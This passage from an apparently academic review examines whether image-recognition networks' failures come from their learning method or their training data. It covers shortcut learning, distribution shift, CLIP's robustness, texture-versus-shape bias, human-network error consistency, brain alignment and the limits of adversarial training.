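These attacks have had mixed results against commercial products. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested published road-sign attacks on commercial driver-assistance systems. One attack worked every time on a particular function, but most worked far less often than the original studies had suggested. One likely reason is that many of the systems keep a detected sign in memory. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) found that altered pictures also reduced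 the accuracy of two newer, downloadable multimodal models.

### Shortcuts

No attacker is needed for a network to fail in this way. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere, like the sticker on the banana. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term in a 2020 review, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their simplest example, a network learned to tell stars from moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did perfectly on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes moved, it labelled them by position. (Recognising objects by texture instead of shape may be a shortcut of the same kind.)

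The standard medical example is a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, who trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study used about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on X-rays from both ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. On X-rays from Indiana University, which it had not trained on, it did so 82% of the time.

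Another network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone would have been correct 86% of the time, counting ties as half.

The group then ran a controlled test. When they selected training X-rays so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When they made the rate ten times higher at one hospital, the score on the original hospitals improved but the score in Indiana did not. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a cue, and it also shows that selecting data carefully can remove a shortcut once somebody knows about it.

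Two years later, many groups repeated the mistake with COVID-19. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of healthy people from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. Alex DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington showed in 2021 that such networks relied partly on text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. That year, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used machine learning to diagnose or assess COVID-19 from chest images, and judged none of them fit for clinical use.

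Later work has refined the idea that a network will use *any* predictive cue. In 2023 Katherine Hermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave networks two cues, one more reliable and the other easier to pick up, for instance because it was larger. The networks often relied more on the easier cue. Linear models showed much less of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce it.

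### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Networks learn shortcuts when the training data favour the wrong cue. Sometimes the data favour neither the right cue nor the wrong one, and what a network learns depends on chance. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called this underspecification. The same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently in use.

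"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of a standard image network trained on ImageNet, which differed only in their random starting point and the order of the pictures. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% and typically differed from that by 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated pictures, they averaged about 20% and typically differed from that by 2.4 points. Networks that graded diabetic eye disease also disagreed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data. A hospital that chose among them by test score would in effect be choosing at random.

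Keller Jordan confirmed part of this in 2024, finding that repeated training runs on ImageNet produced models with very little difference in underlying accuracy on pictures like the training images. A larger test set of the same kind would therefore not help much in choosing between them. D'Amour's group recommended separate tests for the conditions a system will meet, but this works only for conditions people anticipate.

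### Older systems had these problems too

The main reply to this thesis is that the failures did not begin with learned features. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier on hand-designed features to identify which of 12 well-known datasets a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Each dataset had its own biases, such as a high share of racing cars or of objects seen from the side, and a car detector trained on one dataset usually did worse on the others.

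Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found an even plainer shortcut in a Fisher-vector system trained on PASCAL VOC 2007. It recognised horses largely by a photographer's copyright tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the system labelled it a horse. A deep network first trained on ImageNet scored about as well on horses but relied mostly on the horse itself.

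These cases, along with the linear classifier that confused 3s and 7s, suggest that the thesis is wrong if it attributes the failures to learned features. The Fisher-vector system learned only its last stage from labels, and that was enough to produce the failure. The failures seem to come from fitting labels to a limited set of examples, which nearly every recogniser since the 1990s has done.

Learned perception changed which cues a classifier can use. Hand-designed features discard harmful cues along with useful ones. A network trained on raw pixels can learn that one hospital's scanner tints its images slightly, but a classifier built on SIFT cannot, because SIFT ignores colour. The network's cues are also harder to list and check than an engineer's formulas. When many products reuse one downloaded network, they may all inherit the same weakness.

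In 2024 Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the dataset-guessing game with a modern network and three huge collections of web pictures, assembled partly to be more varied than the old ones. The network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures. People who tried it were right about 45% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

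## The view that the failures shrink with more data and larger models

Many researchers accept that early networks made these mistakes but blame the training pictures more than the method. The 2012 network learned from ImageNet photographs, many from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a broader collection might have contained fewer shortcuts.

In the banana example, suppose the training pictures come from many shops, and half of the ripe bananas and half of the green ones have a price sticker. For one banana of each of the four kinds, the total effect of yellowness on the error is −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.6. The sticker's effects, −0.5 from the ripe banana that has one and +0.5 from the green one, cancel out. Backpropagation therefore raises the weight for yellowness and does not change the sticker's weight, even though the method is the same.

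The strongest version of this view is that training large enough models on more varied pictures will remove most ordinary errors. (Deliberate attacks are a harder case.) If this is right, broader training should improve accuracy more on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than on familiar ones.

### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, started with about the mildest change possible. They collected 10,000 new test photographs by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, with Flickr pictures from a similar period and nearly the same instructions to crowdsourcing workers. Every model they tested did worse on the new pictures:

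| Model | Correct on first guess, original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| The 2012 network | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| Best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |

The Fisher-vector system was weaker than the version entered in the 2012 contest, but it lost about as many points as the networks did, so hand-designed features did not reduce the drop.

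Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new pictures, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This counts against an obvious explanation, overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have gained little on the new pictures.

The choice of pictures mattered much more. Workers had selected the photographs that matched each category from a grid, and they chose some photographs more often than others. When the group built a test set from pictures that 93% of workers had selected on average, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. On a set with an average of 73%, they scored about 12 points lower. Selection rates can't be the whole explanation, because workers selected the original test pictures only 71% of the time. Still, a 14-point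 difference between two sets of correctly labelled photographs shows how narrow the networks' competence was. In a smaller trial with CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model that scores higher on unfamiliar pictures may simply be better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness:

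ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the unfamiliar one. The function β gives the accuracy on the unfamiliar test that ordinary models with the same acc₁ usually reach. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, the results of Recht and colleagues give roughly

β = 1.11 × acc₁ − 20.2

The 152-layer ResNet scored 78.3 on the original test, so the formula predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7 on the new one. It actually scored 67.0, and its effective robustness is only 0.3 points. (Taori and colleagues fitted a slightly curved line, so their own values differ a little.)

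"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Seven of the tests used unaltered pictures from other sources, such as video frames and household objects photographed from odd angles against random backgrounds. Most techniques designed to make networks more robust gave no improvement on these seven tests beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. Many of the techniques did help with artificial changes such as added noise, but those gains did not reliably predict gains on unaltered pictures.

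Extra training data was the main exception, though the gains were small and uneven. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, some networks first trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while another, trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google, had −0.2 points. Taori and colleagues concluded that even 1,000 times more data left most of the gap open, and that closing it would probably take new algorithmic ideas. That was a fair reading in 2020, and it counted against the view that the failures shrink with scale.

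### CLIP and the variety of pictures

A few months later OpenAI presented CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, adjusting the weights so that a picture's numbers were close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To label a new picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest. It can therefore label ImageNet's test pictures without training on ImageNet's labels.

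The best version of CLIP scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test. For a model with that score, the formula predicts 64.4% on the rebuilt test, but CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness was about 5.7 points. Across all seven natural tests, CLIP models reduced the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures by up to 75%.

OpenAI's researchers then used ImageNet's training pictures to fit a linear classifier to CLIP's features. Accuracy on the original test rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven natural tests fell slightly. On the rebuilt test, the fitted version scored 75.9%, only 1.3 points above the formula's prediction. A little training on a narrow collection had removed most of CLIP's advantage, which supports the view that narrow training data caused the failures.

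CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so the result did not show which difference mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that people had originally posted on Flickr with about 464,000 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with the usual labels. The two kinds of network were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

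They also trained a network on a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr pictures, first without any text and then with labels found by searching the captions for category names. It was nearly as robust as a network trained in CLIP's way on the same collection. Captions had helped mainly by making varied pictures easier to collect, since nobody had to sort them into categories.

Quantity alone did not have this effect. Training on a random fraction of the same collection lowers a network's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged, and OpenAI had found that the size of its CLIP models did not affect it either. Larger models and datasets still raise scores on unfamiliar pictures, but only by as much as the usual trend predicts. The thesis should therefore be narrowed to say that the failures shrink mainly with more varied data. Even then the gain has limits, since *Benchmarking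 Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did no better than standard models outside the natural tests.

### People and networks on distorted pictures

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Five sets contained sketches, silhouettes, outlines, pictures repainted in an artist's style, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other twelve used changes such as blur, noise, low contrast, false colours and rotation.

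Ninety people took part in a darkened laboratory and gave 85,120 answers. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and the person then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or aeroplane. The researchers gave the same task to 52 networks. This table shows five of them:

| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy | Agreement with people's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
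| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, trained on more data | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP came close to human accuracy overall, the large transformer exceeded it, and Noisy Student exceeded it by a wide margin. The best networks beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures whose shape and texture conflicted.

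Training set size had the largest effect on accuracy, as the two ResNet-50 rows suggest, although their training methods also differed. Larger networks helped too. Among six ResNets trained on the same 14 million pictures, the smallest scored 65.4% and the best 69.4%. But a large training set was not always enough, and a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did surprisingly badly despite being trained on 400 million pictures.

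The last column of the table needs some explanation. Two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures even if their mistakes have nothing in common, so the measure, called error consistency, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a network are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

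Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 networks, but its errors matched people's less than an ordinary ResNet-50's did. CLIP's errors matched people's most closely, though still much less than people's errors matched one another's. More accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes on the five sets where people did better, but not on the other twelve. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will fail where a person would expect it to, which matters to anyone supervising it.

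Networks agreed much more with each other, especially when they had learned from the same pictures. On sketches, the error consistency between a ResNet-50 and a VGG, which has a quite different design, was 0.74. It was 0.44 between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones, so the training data affected the errors more than the network's design did.

People might have done better with more than a fifth of a second to look, and networks trained on web pictures had probably seen some of these distortions before. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *LAION-C*. They easily found blurred, noisy and snowy pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images, so they devised six distortions that were unlikely to occur there. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another breaks it up into bent vertical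 lines. They gave nineteen people 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

The best of the 58 models tested matched or beat the best people. This is stronger evidence for the thesis than the 2021 result, although the distorted objects still came from ImageNet's categories. General-purpose models of the time, such as GPT-4o, had considerable difficulty.

### Did the test pictures leak into the training data?

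One objection is that models trained on much of the web may have already seen the test pictures. OpenAI checked CLIP's training data for copies of pictures from 35 test collections. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a median overlap of 2.2%. In 28 of the collections, the copies changed overall accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on photographs of birds. The researchers could not confirm that their program had found every copy among the 400 million training pictures.

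ObjectNet, the collection of household objects at odd angles, avoids this problem because its photographs date from after OpenAI had assembled CLIP's training data. CLIP scored 72.3% on it and Noisy Student scored 68.5%, although Noisy Student was 12 points better than CLIP on ImageNet.

A subtler version of the objection is that the web contains many pictures similar to the test pictures. Sketches, for example, are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs but common on the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that similarity did matter. A version of CLIP trained on LAION classified 35% of test sketches correctly when its training data contained nothing very similar, and up to 69% when the data contained a near copy.

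They then removed every training picture that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet picture did, about 8.3 million of 200 million, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%.

Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the experiment left many other sketches in the training data, so a network tested on a sketch of a dog could still have learned from sketches of cats. The result does not show how CLIP would handle a style of picture absent from its training data. This matters little for sorting holiday photographs, because the web covers most of what people photograph, but it matters more for images from a new type of medical scanner.

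### General-purpose models in September 2026

The six leading models that Rasheed and colleagues tested in September 2026 are much broader than CLIP. The study covered 34 abilities, using 55 benchmarks. These are some of the results for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six overall, next to the human scores reported for the same tests:

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 98.0 |
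| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Solving mathematical problems from pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Reading supports this view most clearly, because all six models scored at least 93.8 and no longer needed a separate text-recognition program. Visual recognition supports it less well. Everyday pictures are plentiful, yet the best model was 22 points behind people and the other five were further back. GPT-6 Astra's score of 77.0 shows that broad training has not yet solved some visual tasks that people find easy. It does not mean that the model misidentifies a quarter of ordinary photographs, because the researchers deliberately chose tests that current models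 had not mastered.

The medical results also vary widely. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on questions about medical images, compared with 45.5 for people, but these questions also test medical knowledge. On pathology slides, it could often find and outline cell nuclei but had trouble naming their types.

Specialised models were still clearly better at tasks that required exact output. In reconstructing a 3D scene from several views, GPT-6 Astra's error was about 2.3 times that of a dedicated network. When it tried to repair damaged photographs with the help of an image generator, the results often looked convincing but changed what was in the picture. For example, its version of a dark photograph of a bowling alley showed five pins instead of four.

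Test pictures in the training data could have raised some of the high scores, since many of the benchmarks have been public for years. Outsiders can't repeat the LAION experiment on GPT-6 Astra without its training data. The study also compared finished models, so it can't separate the effect of more varied pictures from that of a larger network or longer reasoning. In some tests, extra reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's cost as much as thirteenfold, sometimes for only a small improvement.

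## Do networks recognise objects by the same evidence as people?

A test score shows how many pictures a network labelled correctly, but not which parts of them it used. Adversarial examples show that a network can respond to changes people hardly notice. If networks also depend on evidence people don't use in ordinary pictures, a network could match people on every existing test and still fail on pictures anyone would find easy, and the people overseeing it could not predict which ones. Such dependence would support the view that the failures come from the method. If broader training leads networks to use the same evidence as people, most of the remaining errors should be on pictures that people also find hard.

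### A cat with elephant skin

A common explanation of convolutional networks was that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made these pictures by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

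A standard ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 71% probability and a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81%. When the cat was shown with the texture of elephant skin, the network labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% probability, and its next guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

The group made 1,280 such pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures. All four networks in the test had labelled the source pictures correctly. People saw each combined picture for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that there was no right or wrong answer. The table leaves out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture:

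| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| The 2012 network | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Classifying ImageNet pictures may not require much knowledge of shape. A modified ResNet-50 that was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and could not relate distant parts of a picture to each other, ranked the correct label in its top five for 70% of ImageNet's test pictures.

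Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network reached only 10% accuracy on these pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, up from 22%, so its design had not prevented it from using shape.

This network was less accurate on normal photographs, with 82.6% top-5 accuracy against 92.9% for the standard one. Training on both kinds of picture, and then again on normal photographs, removed this gap in accuracy and raised the object detection score on PASCAL VOC from 70.7 to 75.1.

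### How cropping hides the shape

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced much of networks' preference for texture to training choices. They first checked whether networks find shape harder to learn than texture. Their cleanest test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little S's. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

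Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, some covering only 8% of a photograph. A crop that small may contain nothing but fur but still be labelled "cat", so the network learns to recognise cats by fur. When trained on central crops instead, a ResNet-50 chose by shape 28.4% of the time, up from 19.5%.

They then went back to random crops but made each crop cover at least 64% of the picture, and added colour changes, blur and noise. When they strengthened these changes and trained the network for longer, it chose the shape 62.2% of the time. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but on ordinary ImageNet pictures it fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Texture is apparently a useful cue on ImageNet, perhaps because many of its dog breeds have similar shapes.

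These percentages exclude the roughly two in five pictures for which each network's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture. The original network matched the shape in 11.7% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 48.4%, and 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) gives the 19.5%. The retrained network matched the shape in 38.3% and the texture in 23.3%.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training pictures changed in sharpness, contrast and colour to follow the development of human sight from infancy. It reports the strongest reliance on shape in any network up to that time.

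### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the 2018 result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy fell.

To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A filter smoothed away fine texture while mostly preserving strong edges, and converting the picture to grey removed its colour. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled the results. The table gives the share of each observer's original accuracy that remained:

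| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four-fifths of its accuracy without fine texture but only slightly more than a quarter without local shape. Training the same design with a modern recipe closed much of the gap with people, which is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' findings. CLIP's results nearly matched people's, but it differs from the ResNets in both design and training.

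The evidence that networks relied on varied with the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on five medical collections and five of satellite or aerial pictures. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, which carries diagnostic information in tissue slides and skin photographs. The chest X-rays contained no colour. The satellite networks depended more on texture, probably because farmland and housing form repeated patterns when seen from above. An experiment on photographs of cats is therefore weak evidence of what a network uses in a tissue slide.

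### Why the two methods disagree

Suppose a network can recognise a dog by either its fur or its ears. Removing the fur leaves the ears, so accuracy hardly falls, and the suppression test finds little reliance on fur. The same network might still label every image of a dog's ears with a cat's fur as "cat". The 2018 method measures which cue determines the label when cues conflict, while the 2025 method measures which cue the network needs to recognise the object, so both results can be true of the same ResNet-50.

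The two groups also defined shape and texture differently. The "bottle texture" of 2018 was a picture of many bottles side by side, which contains a lot of local shape. Burgert and colleagues add that the transferred texture often covered the background too, which gave it an advantage. People had answered by clicking on category icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Suppression has its own faults. Cutting a picture into 36 squares and shuffling them creates false edges, which could confuse a network even if it made no use of local shape. By the group's own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine texture, so the test may understate how much networks need that texture.

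Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a more basic problem with the 2018 pictures. People often disagreed about which textures they showed, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The group collected 6,000 new pictures with clearer shapes and textures, which raised the score for texture to 0.80. A standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. The researchers chose categories for their distinctive shapes or textures, so the new test may not represent ImageNet as a whole.

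The evidence no longer supports a general claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture. There is still good evidence that early ones used shape differently from people, since shuffling small pieces of an image impaired their recognition much more than people's.

### Comparing mistakes

Another approach tests whether people and networks make mistakes on the same pictures, rather than which cues they use. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure of this called error consistency, which a 2021 comparison applied to 52 networks.

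The score is harder to interpret when the two observers differ in accuracy. Suppose a person labels 75 of 100 silhouettes correctly and a network labels 54 correctly, which is close to the average scores in one of their experiments. Both are right on 46 pictures and both wrong on 17, so they agree on 63%. Agreement by chance would be 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52, so their error consistency is

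(0.63 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.23

This network could never reach a consistency of 1, because it makes 46 errors and the person makes only 25. Even if it failed on every picture the person got wrong, the two would agree on only 79% of the pictures, which gives a consistency of 0.56. A low consistency can therefore be partly due to a difference in accuracy.

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, had a consistency of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with the ResNet-50.

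In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) recalculated the 2021 results with margins of error. People still agreed with each other more than with any network, but no network's score was clearly different from those ranked next to it. Klein and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 answers per observer, at an accuracy of around 75%.

A high consistency score would not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann point out that two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different steps. Low consistency between equally accurate observers is more informative, because observers who used the same evidence in the same way should find the same pictures hard.

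### Mild and severe distortions

Averaging over many distortions can hide where networks and people differ. It is also not obvious how much blur is as severe as a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore measured severity by its effect on people. For each of 65 conditions in the 2021 data, they calculated how far people's accuracy fell below their accuracy on undistorted pictures, in units of the normal variation between people. They then sorted the conditions into four groups, from almost undistorted to so severe that people were guessing, and left the most severe group out of the comparison with networks.

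One study combined error consistency with a stricter measure, which counts how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. CLIP and similar models trained on pictures with text made the most human-like errors overall. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortion, the transformers resembled people more, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and for one kind of noise.

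No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. On LAION-C, where the best models were as accurate as the best people, Li and colleagues found that error consistency between models and people was only 0.15 to 0.45.

Some newer models have done better on a narrower test. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 80 of the 2018 silhouettes to 45 models, including several general-purpose ones. Of these, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four reached the average consistency between two people, 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency, 0.589. Its successors, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were slightly more accurate, but their consistency was only 0.329 and 0.389.

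These scores are imprecise because the test used 80 pictures, and a silhouette contains no texture that could mislead a model. Still, the four models show that a model can combine high accuracy with human-like errors, at least for outlines.

### Are better networks better models of human vision?

The question also matters to neuroscientists. About a year after the 2012 network, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects could predict how neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. In tests of this kind, researchers record neurons while a monkey looks at pictures, fit a weighted sum of the outputs of a network's units to each neuron's responses, and check the prediction on new pictures. At first, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better, which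 raised hopes that engineers would explain vision as a by-product of their work.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that networks no longer predict neurons' responses better as they become more accurate. Among the best-predicting networks at each level of accuracy on ImageNet, predictions improved up to about 70% accuracy, where the networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then got worse. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 network that beat people on ImageNet predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

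The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of ImageNet pictures that matter for recognition, and compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The match between the two also rose at first with the networks' accuracy and then fell, as some networks came to use backgrounds and even watermarks. Training a network to use the parts people marked improved its match with the neurons.

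Other studies, by contrast, have found similarities between networks and the human brain. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared more than 600 vision and language models with human brain activity and found that better models matched it more closely. For vision models, the correlation between performance and similarity to brain activity was 0.53. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) varied the size and training data of one family of networks and found that the largest ones, trained on the most photographs from ordinary cameras, were the most brain-like.

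These results conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation across hundreds of models can stay positive even if the trend reverses among the few best. The answer also depends on whether researchers compare networks with human behaviour or with neurons. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), which trained over 600 models under controlled conditions, found that the match with behaviour kept improving with size while the match with neurons levelled off. A levelling-off could come from the networks, but *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) raises the possibility that it could also come from having too few recordings.

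### A more decisive experiment

Researchers could combine the two kinds of test by weakening one cue at a time, as Burgert and colleagues did, and recording which individual pictures each person and network can no longer recognise. They would need well over 1,000 pictures, and would have to adjust the distortions so that people and networks were about equally accurate. They should also include a few kinds of distortion that are unlikely to have appeared in the networks' training data.

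If networks trained on more varied pictures failed to recognise the same pictures as people did, and gave the same wrong answers about as often as two people do, that would strongly suggest that they use similar evidence. If the gap remained as accuracy rose, that would support the view that the failures come from the method, at least for current ways of training. The dispute over neurons needs a similar control, comparing networks of one design, trained on increasing amounts of data, with the same recordings. If the match to the recordings declined within that series, it would support Linsley and colleagues much better than a decline across networks that differ in many ways.

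## How much reliability has scale bought?

An image recogniser can misread an ordinary picture or one that someone has altered to fool it. Larger models and more data have greatly reduced errors on ordinary pictures, but they have helped much less against deliberate attacks, even on the tiny photographs that researchers have studied most.

### Training a network on attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the training program keeps attacking its own network. For each training picture, it looks for the small change that raises the network's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training pictures, of

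max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where no value in δ exceeds 8/255

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, δ the change to each pixel value and L the error. The limit means no pixel value can change by more than eight of the 255 brightness steps.

Finding the worst possible change exactly is impractical, so the program approximates it using backpropagation, which can calculate each pixel's effect on the error as well as each weight's. Starting from a small random change, the program moves every pixel value two steps in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any value past the limit, and repeats this ten times. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that this takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

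Researchers usually use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to measure progress against adversarial attacks. The best networks label almost all of the unaltered photographs correctly. On photographs altered to fool them, the best accuracy rose from 44% to 71% in six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Many of the leading networks were very large and came from companies with big computing budgets, so the group asked how far additional computing power could raise accuracy under attack.

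Researchers trained 320 networks of different sizes, with different training settings. The best accuracy under attack grew roughly in proportion to the amount of computation raised to the power 0.01. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise 60% to only 61.4%. The networks that used extra training pictures all had the same million computer-generated ones, so this result is little evidence of what much more data could do.

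Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data as well. They fitted their results with a formula of this form:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E does not, but it is lower when the generated pictures are more realistic. Their best network, trained on 300 million generated pictures, reached 74% accuracy under attack. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training pictures. They estimated that matching people would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

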